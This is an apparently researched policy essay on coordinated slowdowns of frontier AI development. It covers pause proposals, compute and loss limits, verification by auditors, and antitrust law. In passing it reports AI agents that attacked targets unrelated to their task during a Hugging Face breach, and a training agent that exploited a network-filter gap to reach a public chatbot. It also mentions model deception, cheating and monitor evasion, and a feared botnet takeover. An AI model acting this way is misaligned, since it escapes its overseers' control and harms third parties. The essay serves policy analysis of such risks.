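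The signatories disagreed about what they wanted. In comments summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become sprawling. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Leo Gao of OpenAI was much less ambivalent. Axios quoted him as writing, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". The list of signatories is good evidence that people across the labs wanted a way to slow down, but only weakly suggests that they would agree on when to use it.

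By September 2026, some leaders of frontier AI developers wanted to slow down together soon. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). On 11 September, Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reported that Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

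Dario Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" the next morning. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

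His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Frontier developers admit embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

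Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying them for this purpose to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do show deception and cheating, so he believed an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. His argument answers the common objection that nobody would know what to do with the time during a pause, but it also makes the value of a slowdown depend on the research done in that time.

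Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, endorsed the essay an hour after it appeared. Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct, as Berkowitz recounts.

None of them specified how fast development should go. According to the Associated Press, Altman said that pacing did not mean stopping and that progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be" because safety work has significant costs. A lab could meet that description by doing the safety work it had already planned. Amodei's definition is stricter because an outside evaluator would have to confirm that a company had taken enough time to align and safeguard its models.

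OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seem to have begun talking before the essay was published. According to Kitson, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in mid-September that the three had been working together on safety for several weeks. Lehane thought collective safety mattered more than first obtaining an exemption from competition law. The public accounts describe work on safety and on a standards body, but do not mention any limit on the pace of development.

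The companies' agreements since then also concern safety controls. The Accord's four layers and December deadlines require audits and oversight, and a company could meet all of them while training models as fast as it liked. In November Amodei proposed that Congress legislate "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", along with pacing more generally. He also praised the White House for setting up an incident hotline with China. Later that month Pachocki proposed common limits, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied that he was eager to work on shared measures. The two companies are therefore still discussing what to measure, and would set the level of any limit after that.

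### OpenAI's own pauses

OpenAI has twice stopped some of its work without waiting for other developers. In August, after the Hugging Face breach, it paused parts of its frontier development for two weeks, including some reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results).

The September pause began with a smaller incident, described in Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). On 20 September an agent that was supposed to look up information in a closed training environment found a gap in the network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company blocked the route and abandoned that training run. It also stopped training its newest models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. ChatGPT and its other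 public services carried on as normal.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI also postponed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but, according to the company's head of safety systems, "didn't quite meet the bar" on unauthorised behaviour.

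OpenAI's pause had a trigger, a scope and a limit, but OpenAI checked its own compliance, judged its own safeguards and decided for itself when to resume. No rival had promised to match the pause, so those that continued broke no commitment. Around this time, according to the same Chinese report, Anthropic paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, but it was responding to incidents of its own.

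A company that stops for eleven days loses about 3% of a year, and less if staff use the time for work they would have had to do anyway. By 22 November OpenAI was publishing data on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and on a newer internal model. The industry as a whole had sped up. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The pauses show that a leading lab can stop and restart, which some had doubted, but they are weak evidence of whether it could hold back for six months while its competitors continued.

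### What to limit

Computing power seems easiest to cap, because chips are expensive and data centres are hard to hide. But a ban on training models with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would have missed much of the progress in 2026. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than that, including some that advanced the frontier. Better methods had contributed more than extra computing power to recent gains.

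A fixed cap on the computing power used for training would become looser every year. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by three quarters each year, then after two years a lab at the cap could train a model that would have needed 16 times as much computing power when the agreement began.

In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) says that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it really bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If smaller clusters are enough, a developer could train a dangerous model without being monitored. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the most powerful ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more, in which case a cap could still cover them.

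Pachocki prefers a limit on what training achieves. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives probability p to the piece that comes next, its loss on that piece is −ln p, and researchers average this over the test text. Perplexity, the measure in Pachocki's title, is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one-half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. If the probability is always one-quarter, the loss is 1.39 and the perplexity is 4.

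A limit on loss would catch the efficiency gains that a cap on computing power misses, because lower loss means better prediction whether it comes from more chips or better methods. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a first step, although he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a trend to the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code that the company had kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Any limit based on the older trend would have been years out of date within months.

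Kaplan supports a limit based on loss but listed three drawbacks, which 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports. Loss leaves out what models learn in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

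Labs could also get around a limit on pre-training loss by making a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its capabilities. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly but could do nearly everything else. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other proposals, and harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

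Kaplan still worries that labs forbidden to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and found evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A lab could manipulate any one of these measures, but would find it harder to make them all look low at once while still building a better model.

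Another approach is to limit the total computing power that a company spends on research into making models more capable, regardless of how much any one model uses. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe a hypothetical company that cuts such research from 66% of its computing power to 20% and gives 51% to serving customers. Sales would recover part of the cost of the slowdown, making this easier to accept than leaving chips idle. Better methods would still let the company do more with that 20%, so the share might have to keep falling.

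### How one lab could tell that another had slowed

A lab can underestimate a rival's pace if it watches only product launches. Anthropic's December data include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model on sale.

Records of computing power would be more useful. In Dean and Larsen's proposal, each company logs all its work in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour), with details such as who ran each job and on which model. It then sorts the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publishes the totals. A lab with 100,000 chips has 72 million GPU-hours available in a 30-day month, so an auditor who has counted the chips knows how many hours the log should account for. If the lab promised to cut capability research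 from 66% to 20% of that total, the hours logged for it should fall from about 47.5 million to 14.4 million.

Dean and Larsen concede that simple logs would not catch a company determined to cheat, for example by labelling capability research as safety work. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all hours, about 4.3 million could be mislabelled, far fewer than the 33 million the lab had promised to give up. The same error would be far more serious if the lab had promised to cut research by only five percentage points, so large slowdowns are easier to verify than small ones.

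Anthropic has proposed publishing three measures: computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well people oversee AI agents. Such figures can still be hard to interpret. Both METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained significantly uncertain about what the evidence on acceleration meant.

A rival deciding whether to keep its own side of an agreement would probably find a rough report every month more useful than a precise one every year. An evaluator embedded in a lab could report only whether the lab was above or below the agreed limit, along with any jobs the evaluator could not classify. The rival would learn quickly if the lab had cheated, without learning how large the lab's lead was or how it trained its models.

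### The lead problem

A slowdown covers only the companies that join. Suppose the best developer outside the agreement would need nine months at normal speed to reach the leading labs' current level. If those labs drop to half speed and the outsider continues at full speed, it gains half a month on them every month and catches up after 9 ÷ 0.5 = 18 months.

But outsiders progress partly by copying the leaders' published research, products and models, so they have less to copy if the leaders slow down. If the outsider's pace falls to three-quarters of normal, it gains only a quarter of a month on the leaders each month and takes 36 months to catch up.

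| Lead | Outsider's speed | Outsider catches up after | Delay gained by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Full | 18 months | 9 months |
| 9 months | Three-quarters | 36 months | 18 months |
| 9 months | Half | Never | No fixed limit |
| 3 months | Full | 6 months | 3 months |

The last column shows how much the slowdown has delayed the leaders by the time the outsider catches them. In the top row, the leaders make nine months' worth of progress in 18 months, a delay of nine months. If the outsider continues at full speed, the delay equals the original lead, however much the leaders slow down. If they stopped completely, the outsider would catch them after nine months, and the delay would again be nine months. Amodei similarly writes that the US lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down alone.

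These numbers are illustrative and apply only if progress is steady. If a more capable AI speeds up research, a lead measured in months can shrink or grow unexpectedly. The most useful variable in the table is the outsider's speed, because the leaders can influence it. Better protection against theft and distillation would make copying harder and let a slowdown safely last longer. The best outsider may also be American. If Meta or SpaceXAI stayed out and was three months behind, the leaders could move at half speed for six months before it caught up.

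### Three objections

David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that slowing down would let less cautious adversaries catch up. On the night Amodei published his essay, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would prove that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

The arithmetic supports his concern about a long slowdown by American companies alone, but not about a short one. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage and may greatly improve safety. OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's six-week training delay also partly meet the dare, although both companies still want legislation.

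Karpf, who favours regulation, observes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, so a slowdown that kept every company in its current place would suit it. If all labs agreed to improve at the same rate, the leader would stay ahead, whereas a level that nobody may cross, as Pachocki proposes, would make the leader stop first and let the others catch up. A lab that mainly wanted to protect its position would therefore prefer a limit on the rate, so the kind of limit a lab supports would help show its motives.

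Aidan Gomez of Cohere objects to the leading labs setting limits on pace as well as safety standards. He opposes letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" write the rules for such an important technology. A limit near the frontier would not restrain Cohere, whose models are well below it, and might help the company compete. But Gomez is right that whoever sets the limit can also decide what counts as safe, and smaller developers might later have to meet standards designed around their largest competitors. The labs would have less of that power if they published the limit, set an expiry date, and let an outside body decide when to lift it. The public would still have no say in the original agreement unless a government took part.

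Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute accepts that a slowdown is possible in theory, but considers it "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world because it would need so much cooperation between companies and across countries. That is a strong objection to a global pause, which Amodei also ranks as the hardest of four possible international agreements. He ranks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the easiest, followed by testing models before release and then a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles while leaving each side able to deter the other.

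A first slowdown could also be much smaller than the one Wachter has in mind. The three or four companies that lead the field are all American, and they could begin without a treaty if competition law allowed it. Wachter would rather see governments hold companies responsible for the risks they create and restrict their access to electricity and water. One country could do that alone, but if its restrictions slowed only its own labs, those labs would risk losing their lead to foreign competitors, as they would under a voluntary agreement.

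## What competition law allows

Three or four American labs could begin a slowdown without a treaty, but they would be competitors agreeing to hold back their products. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Justice Department can prosecute companies and executives who break it, state attorneys general can sue, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

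### What counts as an agreement

A lab that slows down alone does not violate Section 1, and neither does one that sees a rival slow down and independently decides to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court ruled that plaintiffs must allege facts that suggest an agreement, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. The agreement need not be in writing. A jury can infer one from circumstances, such as a series of meetings followed by steps that would have made no commercial sense for a company acting alone.

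In the repeated game described earlier, each company stays careful as long as the other does. Two labs could still lawfully behave that way without discussing it, if each relied on an evaluator's published reports about the other.

Even a public statement can lead to a competition case. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, accused the coupon publisher Valassis of using a call with investors to invite its only rival to stop a price war. The FTC can challenge such an invitation under its own statute even if nobody accepts. A lab's promise to slow down if its competitors do could look like a similar invitation.

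Asking the government to impose a slowdown is much safer. Since a 1961 case about railway companies, competitors have generally been free to lobby together for new laws, including laws that would limit competition. But encouragement from officials does not exempt companies from competition law. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, and said that tacit approval from government employees would not have given them immunity. The White House's support for the Accord would therefore not protect the signatories if they later agreed to limit development.

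### The per se rule and the rule of reason

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing and limits on output, under the per se rule, without considering any justification. If a judge applied the per se rule to an agreement to pause, evidence that the paused models were dangerous would not help the labs.

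Limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se, but the Supreme Court made an exception in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The NCAA, which runs American college sport, had restricted how many football games universities could show on television. The Court applied the rule of reason because teams must agree on some rules to have a league at all. The NCAA still lost. Labs would find it harder to use this exception, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

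Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association forbade its members to compete on price before a client chose an engineer. It argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods would practically repeal the Act, because cars, drugs, aircraft parts and countless other products can cause serious harm.

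A lab defending a joint safety measure would therefore do better to argue that the measure helps competition. Common tests, for instance, let customers compare products. That argument is much less convincing for a pause, which gives customers nothing new to compare. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, because the dangers of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who never bought the product. He would not expect a company's lawyers to rely on that leniency.

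### From publishing research to pausing

The legal risk depends on how far the labs restrict what they sell, and when:

| What the labs do | Legal risk | Why | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety research | Very low | Each company decides alone, and anyone can use the results | Agreeing what not to study |
| Share vulnerabilities | Low | Details of an attack reveal little about prices or products | Adding launch plans |
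| Set a testing standard | Low to moderate | Courts usually weigh the benefits | Rules that shut out a rival |
| Use a common auditor | Moderate | Hiring an auditor restricts nobody | One lab's failure obliges the others to stop |
| Agree release dates | High | Customers wait longer for products | Dates with no link to a safety test |
| Agree to pause | Highest | Competitors directly limit output | No condition for resuming |

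A 1984 law reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge research ventures by the rule of reason, and a venture that notifies the government pays only actual damages, rather than triple damages, if it loses a lawsuit. Labs could use this law for a joint project on interpreting models' internal workings. The law does not generally protect agreements that restrict what participants research outside the venture, so an agreement to pause AI development would not qualify.

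Developers that share vulnerabilities can point to a 2014 statement by the Justice Department and the FTC that properly designed exchanges about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum's rules fit that description well because they allow members to use what they receive only for safety and security. Sharing news about an unreleased model's abilities is riskier, because competitors can learn from it what a company is about to sell.

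Companies can use testing standards to shut out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members to a fire-safety association so that they could vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. They argued that burning plastic gave off toxic fumes. The maker of the plastic product sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in its favour. A group of labs that wrote a standard only they could meet might face a similar claim from a smaller developer.

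Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a Standards Authority modelled on FINRA, a self-regulatory body for the US securities industry. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA and approves its rules. Partly because of such supervision, courts have held that competition law does not apply to some of the industry's self-regulation. A standards body without government oversight could not count on the same treatment.

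Labs that share an auditor still run an antitrust risk even if each signs a separate contract. In 2015 an appeals court found that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, although each had its own contract with Apple. Felstead considers a mutual auditor more defensible than a direct pausing agreement, but points out that one firm's failed test would still suppress another firm's output. Each contract would be safer if it covered only the signing lab's own models. The auditor could publish any failure, and each of the other labs would decide independently whether to stop.

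### Why an effective pause is hard to defend

Felstead identifies the central difficulty with a coordinated pause: the features that make it work are also the ones that prove an agreement and its terms. He names four:

- Commitment gives each lab a reason to trust the others, and gives a plaintiff evidence that they agreed.
- A duty to notify competitors of a failed test leaves a record of the companies telling one another when to stop.
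- Verification shows each lab that the others have stopped. Price-fixing cartels monitor their members for the same reason.
- Penalties deter cheating, but companies rarely accept penalties for breaking a promise they never made.

If the labs removed all four, each could decide for itself whether to pause. That would raise little legal concern but probably wouldn't achieve much.

Verification seems the easiest of the four to keep, because a lab can admit evaluators and let them publish without any promise from a rival. Each lab could then respond to the reports on its rivals, and if these came quickly, that might sustain restraint. But no lab could hold another to a commitment, and a private call between two chief executives about the latest report might turn lawful reactions into an alleged conspiracy.

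A lawsuit can harm a lab even if the lab does not lose in court. Felstead mentions years of litigation, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general who may sue even if federal officials choose not to. He believes that uncertainty about the law already discourages some cooperation on safety. However, the labs have exchanged warnings, tested each other's models and signed the Accord under existing law. The law could explain why they have not agreed to slow down, but so could each company's fear of losing its lead.

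### When car makers cooperated on smog

The US government's case against the car industry shows how joint work on safety can go wrong. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to hold back equipment for reducing air pollution from cars.

The companies pooled their research on smog and let one another use the resulting patents for free, which sounded public-spirited. But the government alleged that they also agreed to introduce anti-smog equipment only on common dates, and that they repeatedly tried to postpone those dates. Under such an agreement, a company would have gained little by inventing a better device, because competitors could use the device for free and the company could not install it before they did.

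Competition from outside the group showed that the manufacturers could move faster than they had claimed. They had told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved four devices from independent suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The manufacturers then said that their own devices would be ready in time.

They settled in 1969 without admitting anything, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and from exchanging confidential technical information about the controls. They also had to license their patents for those controls free of charge.

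A pause on dangerous models would differ from this because it would delay the hazard rather than the remedy. But the two can be hard to separate. Suppose five labs agree that none will introduce a new safeguard until all are ready, so that no company's product becomes more restrictive than its rivals'. They could call this a common safety standard, though it would delay the best safeguard until the slowest lab had caught up. Labs that cooperate on safety should therefore leave every member free to adopt stronger safeguards than the others and to adopt them sooner.

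### The European exception

Labs that sell in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limiting "technical development", which describes a pause closely. But an agreement can escape the ban if it meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
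- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving that benefit.
- The companies do not eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to let manufacturers agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient washing machines. It counted the benefit to the environment as well as customers' lower electricity bills. An agreement between AI developers not to sell models without certain safeguards would be similar. A halt by every leading lab would be harder to justify under the last condition, since it could leave almost no competition in making models more capable.

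The Commission has also punished an agreement like the alleged smog conspiracy. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the arrangement.

Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI and Antitrust* (2021) analysed proposals for cooperation between AI developers, mainly under EU law. It found that some proposals, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a rival and help it, could conflict with competition law, but that careful design could reduce the conflict. The European exception gives companies a recognised way to argue that a restriction benefits the public, whereas US courts focus more narrowly on competition.

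### The lawsuit over September's statements

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). They want to represent other paying subscribers, and seek triple damages and an order to end the alleged agreement.

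The plaintiffs describe Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as the offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance. They also allege that company representatives had met regularly in a working group since July. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the filing contains no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Sam Altman's decision not to wait for one as evidence of intent. But a company may ask whether a plan is lawful simply out of caution.

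The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they won't need to if the court applies the per se rule, because sincere motives would then be no defence.

They argue that subscribers are harmed because they pay the same price for models that improve more slowly. For example, suppose competition would have made a $20 subscription worth $24 to a customer by next year, but a slowdown leaves it worth $22. The customer loses $2 a month, which becomes $6 when damages are tripled. For ten million subscribers, that would be $60 million a month.

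Proving that loss will be difficult. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too recent to have affected any product. The four leaders also never named a common pace. The clearest promise among the replies was OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which does not restrict output. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures showing that their models were improving faster than before.

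By early October no company had responded to the complaint, and the court had not allowed the plaintiffs to represent a wider class. Responses were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled its first case conference for 23 December. If the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs could demand internal messages and notes from the alleged working group. That prospect alone may make the labs more guarded when they discuss safety.

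### The dispute over an exemption

Amodei wrote in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", the Associated Press reported. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start giving the public more confidence in AI safety. Both could be right, because companies can let in auditors and write tests without a waiver but would have good reason to want one before discussing how fast to develop their models.

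Earlier in the year, before the essay appeared, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. But no exemption was in force when the subscribers sued. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to give one to such powerful companies.

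The administration was hostile too. On 15 September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that sought both regulation and an antitrust exemption. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he called this a personal opinion. Ferguson feared that new rules would keep out challengers while the exemption let established companies cooperate. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the companies had approached both Congress and regulators, seeking a broad exemption.

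Ferguson's worry applies more to some exemptions than to others. If an exemption let the leading labs decide which tests every developer must pass, they could keep newcomers out. An exemption that covered only limits on the participants' own development, such as a six-month pause in training larger models, would protect incumbents less, because newcomers could use the time to catch up. But executives who met lawfully to discuss the pace of development might be tempted to discuss prices too.

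### Five ways to change the legal risk

Governments and courts could leave the law alone or reduce the uncertainty in several ways:

| Remedy | Best argument for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Courts can already distinguish safety work from collusion | Cautious lawyers may block useful cooperation |
| Agency guidance | Officials can issue and amend it without Congress | It does not bind courts, states or customers |
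| Business review letter | A company gets an answer about one specific plan | The Justice Department can change its mind, and others can still sue |
| Statutory exemption | It could protect a voluntary pause from private lawsuits as well as prosecution | It might shelter incumbents |
| Legal duty to stop | Labs would be obeying a law rather than an agreement | Congress has to pass it and choose a sensible threshold |

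The best argument for leaving the law unchanged is that labs can already do most safety work lawfully. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing options leave labs more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of competition experts. One thought a standards organisation could address safety under the current rules, but another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

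Most of the panel opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Officials can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law, which is useful when the technology changes every few months. One expert also favoured guidance because, if agencies or courts started to excuse harm to competition when an agreement made people safer, companies could ask them to excuse it for many other social goals. The expert thought the agencies lacked both the remit and the expertise to weigh such benefits against harm to competition, and doubted that *Professional Engineers* allows it.

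The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a joint public inquiry into replacing them, and several respondents asked for protection for joint safety work by AI labs. The Chamber's experts were still asking for guidance in mid-November, so the inquiry had apparently not yet produced the clear rules the labs wanted. Felstead wants new guidelines to set out when a court should judge a pausing arrangement under the rule of reason.

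A business review letter is narrower. A company describes a plan, and the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge it. In 2000 the department used one to clear a plan to exchange information about cyberattacks, proposed by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research body for power companies. Labs could ask about one scheme, such as a common auditor whose findings each lab was free to act on or ignore. Even a refusal would help them redesign the scheme. But one of the Chamber's experts doubted that today's agencies would handle such requests well, and another stressed that the reply would have to be prompt.

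A statutory exemption is most useful for a voluntary pause with firm commitments and penalties, the agreement that the other options protect least. Congress has written limited exemptions before. A 2006 law on pandemic preparedness let companies developing drugs and vaccines make certain agreements under government supervision, but only with the Attorney General's approval. A similar law for AI could expire after two years, ban any discussion of prices, and require officials to attend the meetings. Critics such as Hanley and Rao would still object. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), they call the labs' request for an exemption "a ruse".

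Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a legal duty to stop, though in June he also thought it the least likely in the near term. If a statute required every developer to halt when a model crossed a specified danger threshold, complying would not be a conspiracy, and a pause could be both enforceable and lawful. The duty would also bind companies that had refused to join a voluntary agreement. But legislators would have to define the threshold in advance, and a poorly chosen one could stop harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

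## What happens to a company that breaks its word

Until labs have a legal duty to stop, backed by legal penalties, anyone who wants to hold a lab to its promises has to rely on penalties that already exist. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the White House Accord, but he did not say what that person could do to a company that ignored it. One critic, Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said the risks would fall only with liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

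### Seven penalties that need no new law

| Penalty | Closest real case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bad publicity | Four labs weakened their pledges to pause | None is known to have restored its pledge |
| Loss of staff | Leaders of an OpenAI safety team resigned in 2024 | OpenAI dissolved the team |
| Loss of customers | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 | The lab suffered for keeping a limit, not for breaking one |
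| Exclusion from a shared body | None known | Untested |
| Breach of contract | Elon Musk sued OpenAI | A jury found that he had sued too late |
| Investor claims | None known over a safety promise | Untested |
| Consumer-protection action | The US government fined Facebook, now Meta, over privacy | $5 billion, seven years after the first settlement |

Publicity works best when the company can fix the problem without giving up much. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing their shares. OpenAI backed down within about a week. Publicity worked less well on the pledges to pause. The AI Safety Index's reviewers accused the four labs of "moving the goalposts", but the labs did not reverse their changes.

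Publicity also puts the least pressure on the companies that most need it. Max Tegmark told Axios that companies had at first shown almost no interest in his institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral still did not answer the latest one, and all four were among the five lowest-ranked companies.

Staff have more leverage, because labs compete hard for a small number of researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI much smarter than people. Both team leaders resigned the following May. One, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team and Leike joined Anthropic. OpenAI lost a leading researcher, but his departure didn't lead it to provide the promised computing power.

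A mass departure would threaten a company much more than a lone resignation. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. But the employees were defending Altman against directors who had accused him of not being candid with the board. When a departing Anthropic researcher accused the company of "gambling with our lives" in September 2026, it replied that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

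Customers can punish a lab for being careful. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in late February 2026 after the company refused to remove safeguards from its model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions, according to Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure*. A court later struck down the blacklisting, according to *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Faegre Drinker. Ordinary business customers might well leave a lab whose agents had damaged their systems, but they are much less likely to notice a skipped test.

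The Frontier Model Forum could in principle expel a member, but it has no public record of doing so. All four labs that weakened their pledges belong to it. They may not have broken its rules, which require only a review process that could delay a model. Expulsion would also cut a careless lab off from warnings about jailbreaks and attackers, which could make its models more dangerous. If the other members went further and refused to deal with the lab, they might face a claim that they had organised an illegal boycott.

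### Going to court

A public promise is usually not a contract, so a member of the public cannot sue a lab for breaking one. Elon Musk had a closer connection to OpenAI, as a founder who had given it money, and he argued in court that it had betrayed its charitable mission by becoming a for-profit company. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a jury in Oakland took about two hours to decide that he had missed a three-year deadline, Fortune (2026) reported. The jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had strayed from its mission, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The case shows that waiting too long can defeat such a claim, but it leaves open whether a court would enforce a lab's founding promises.

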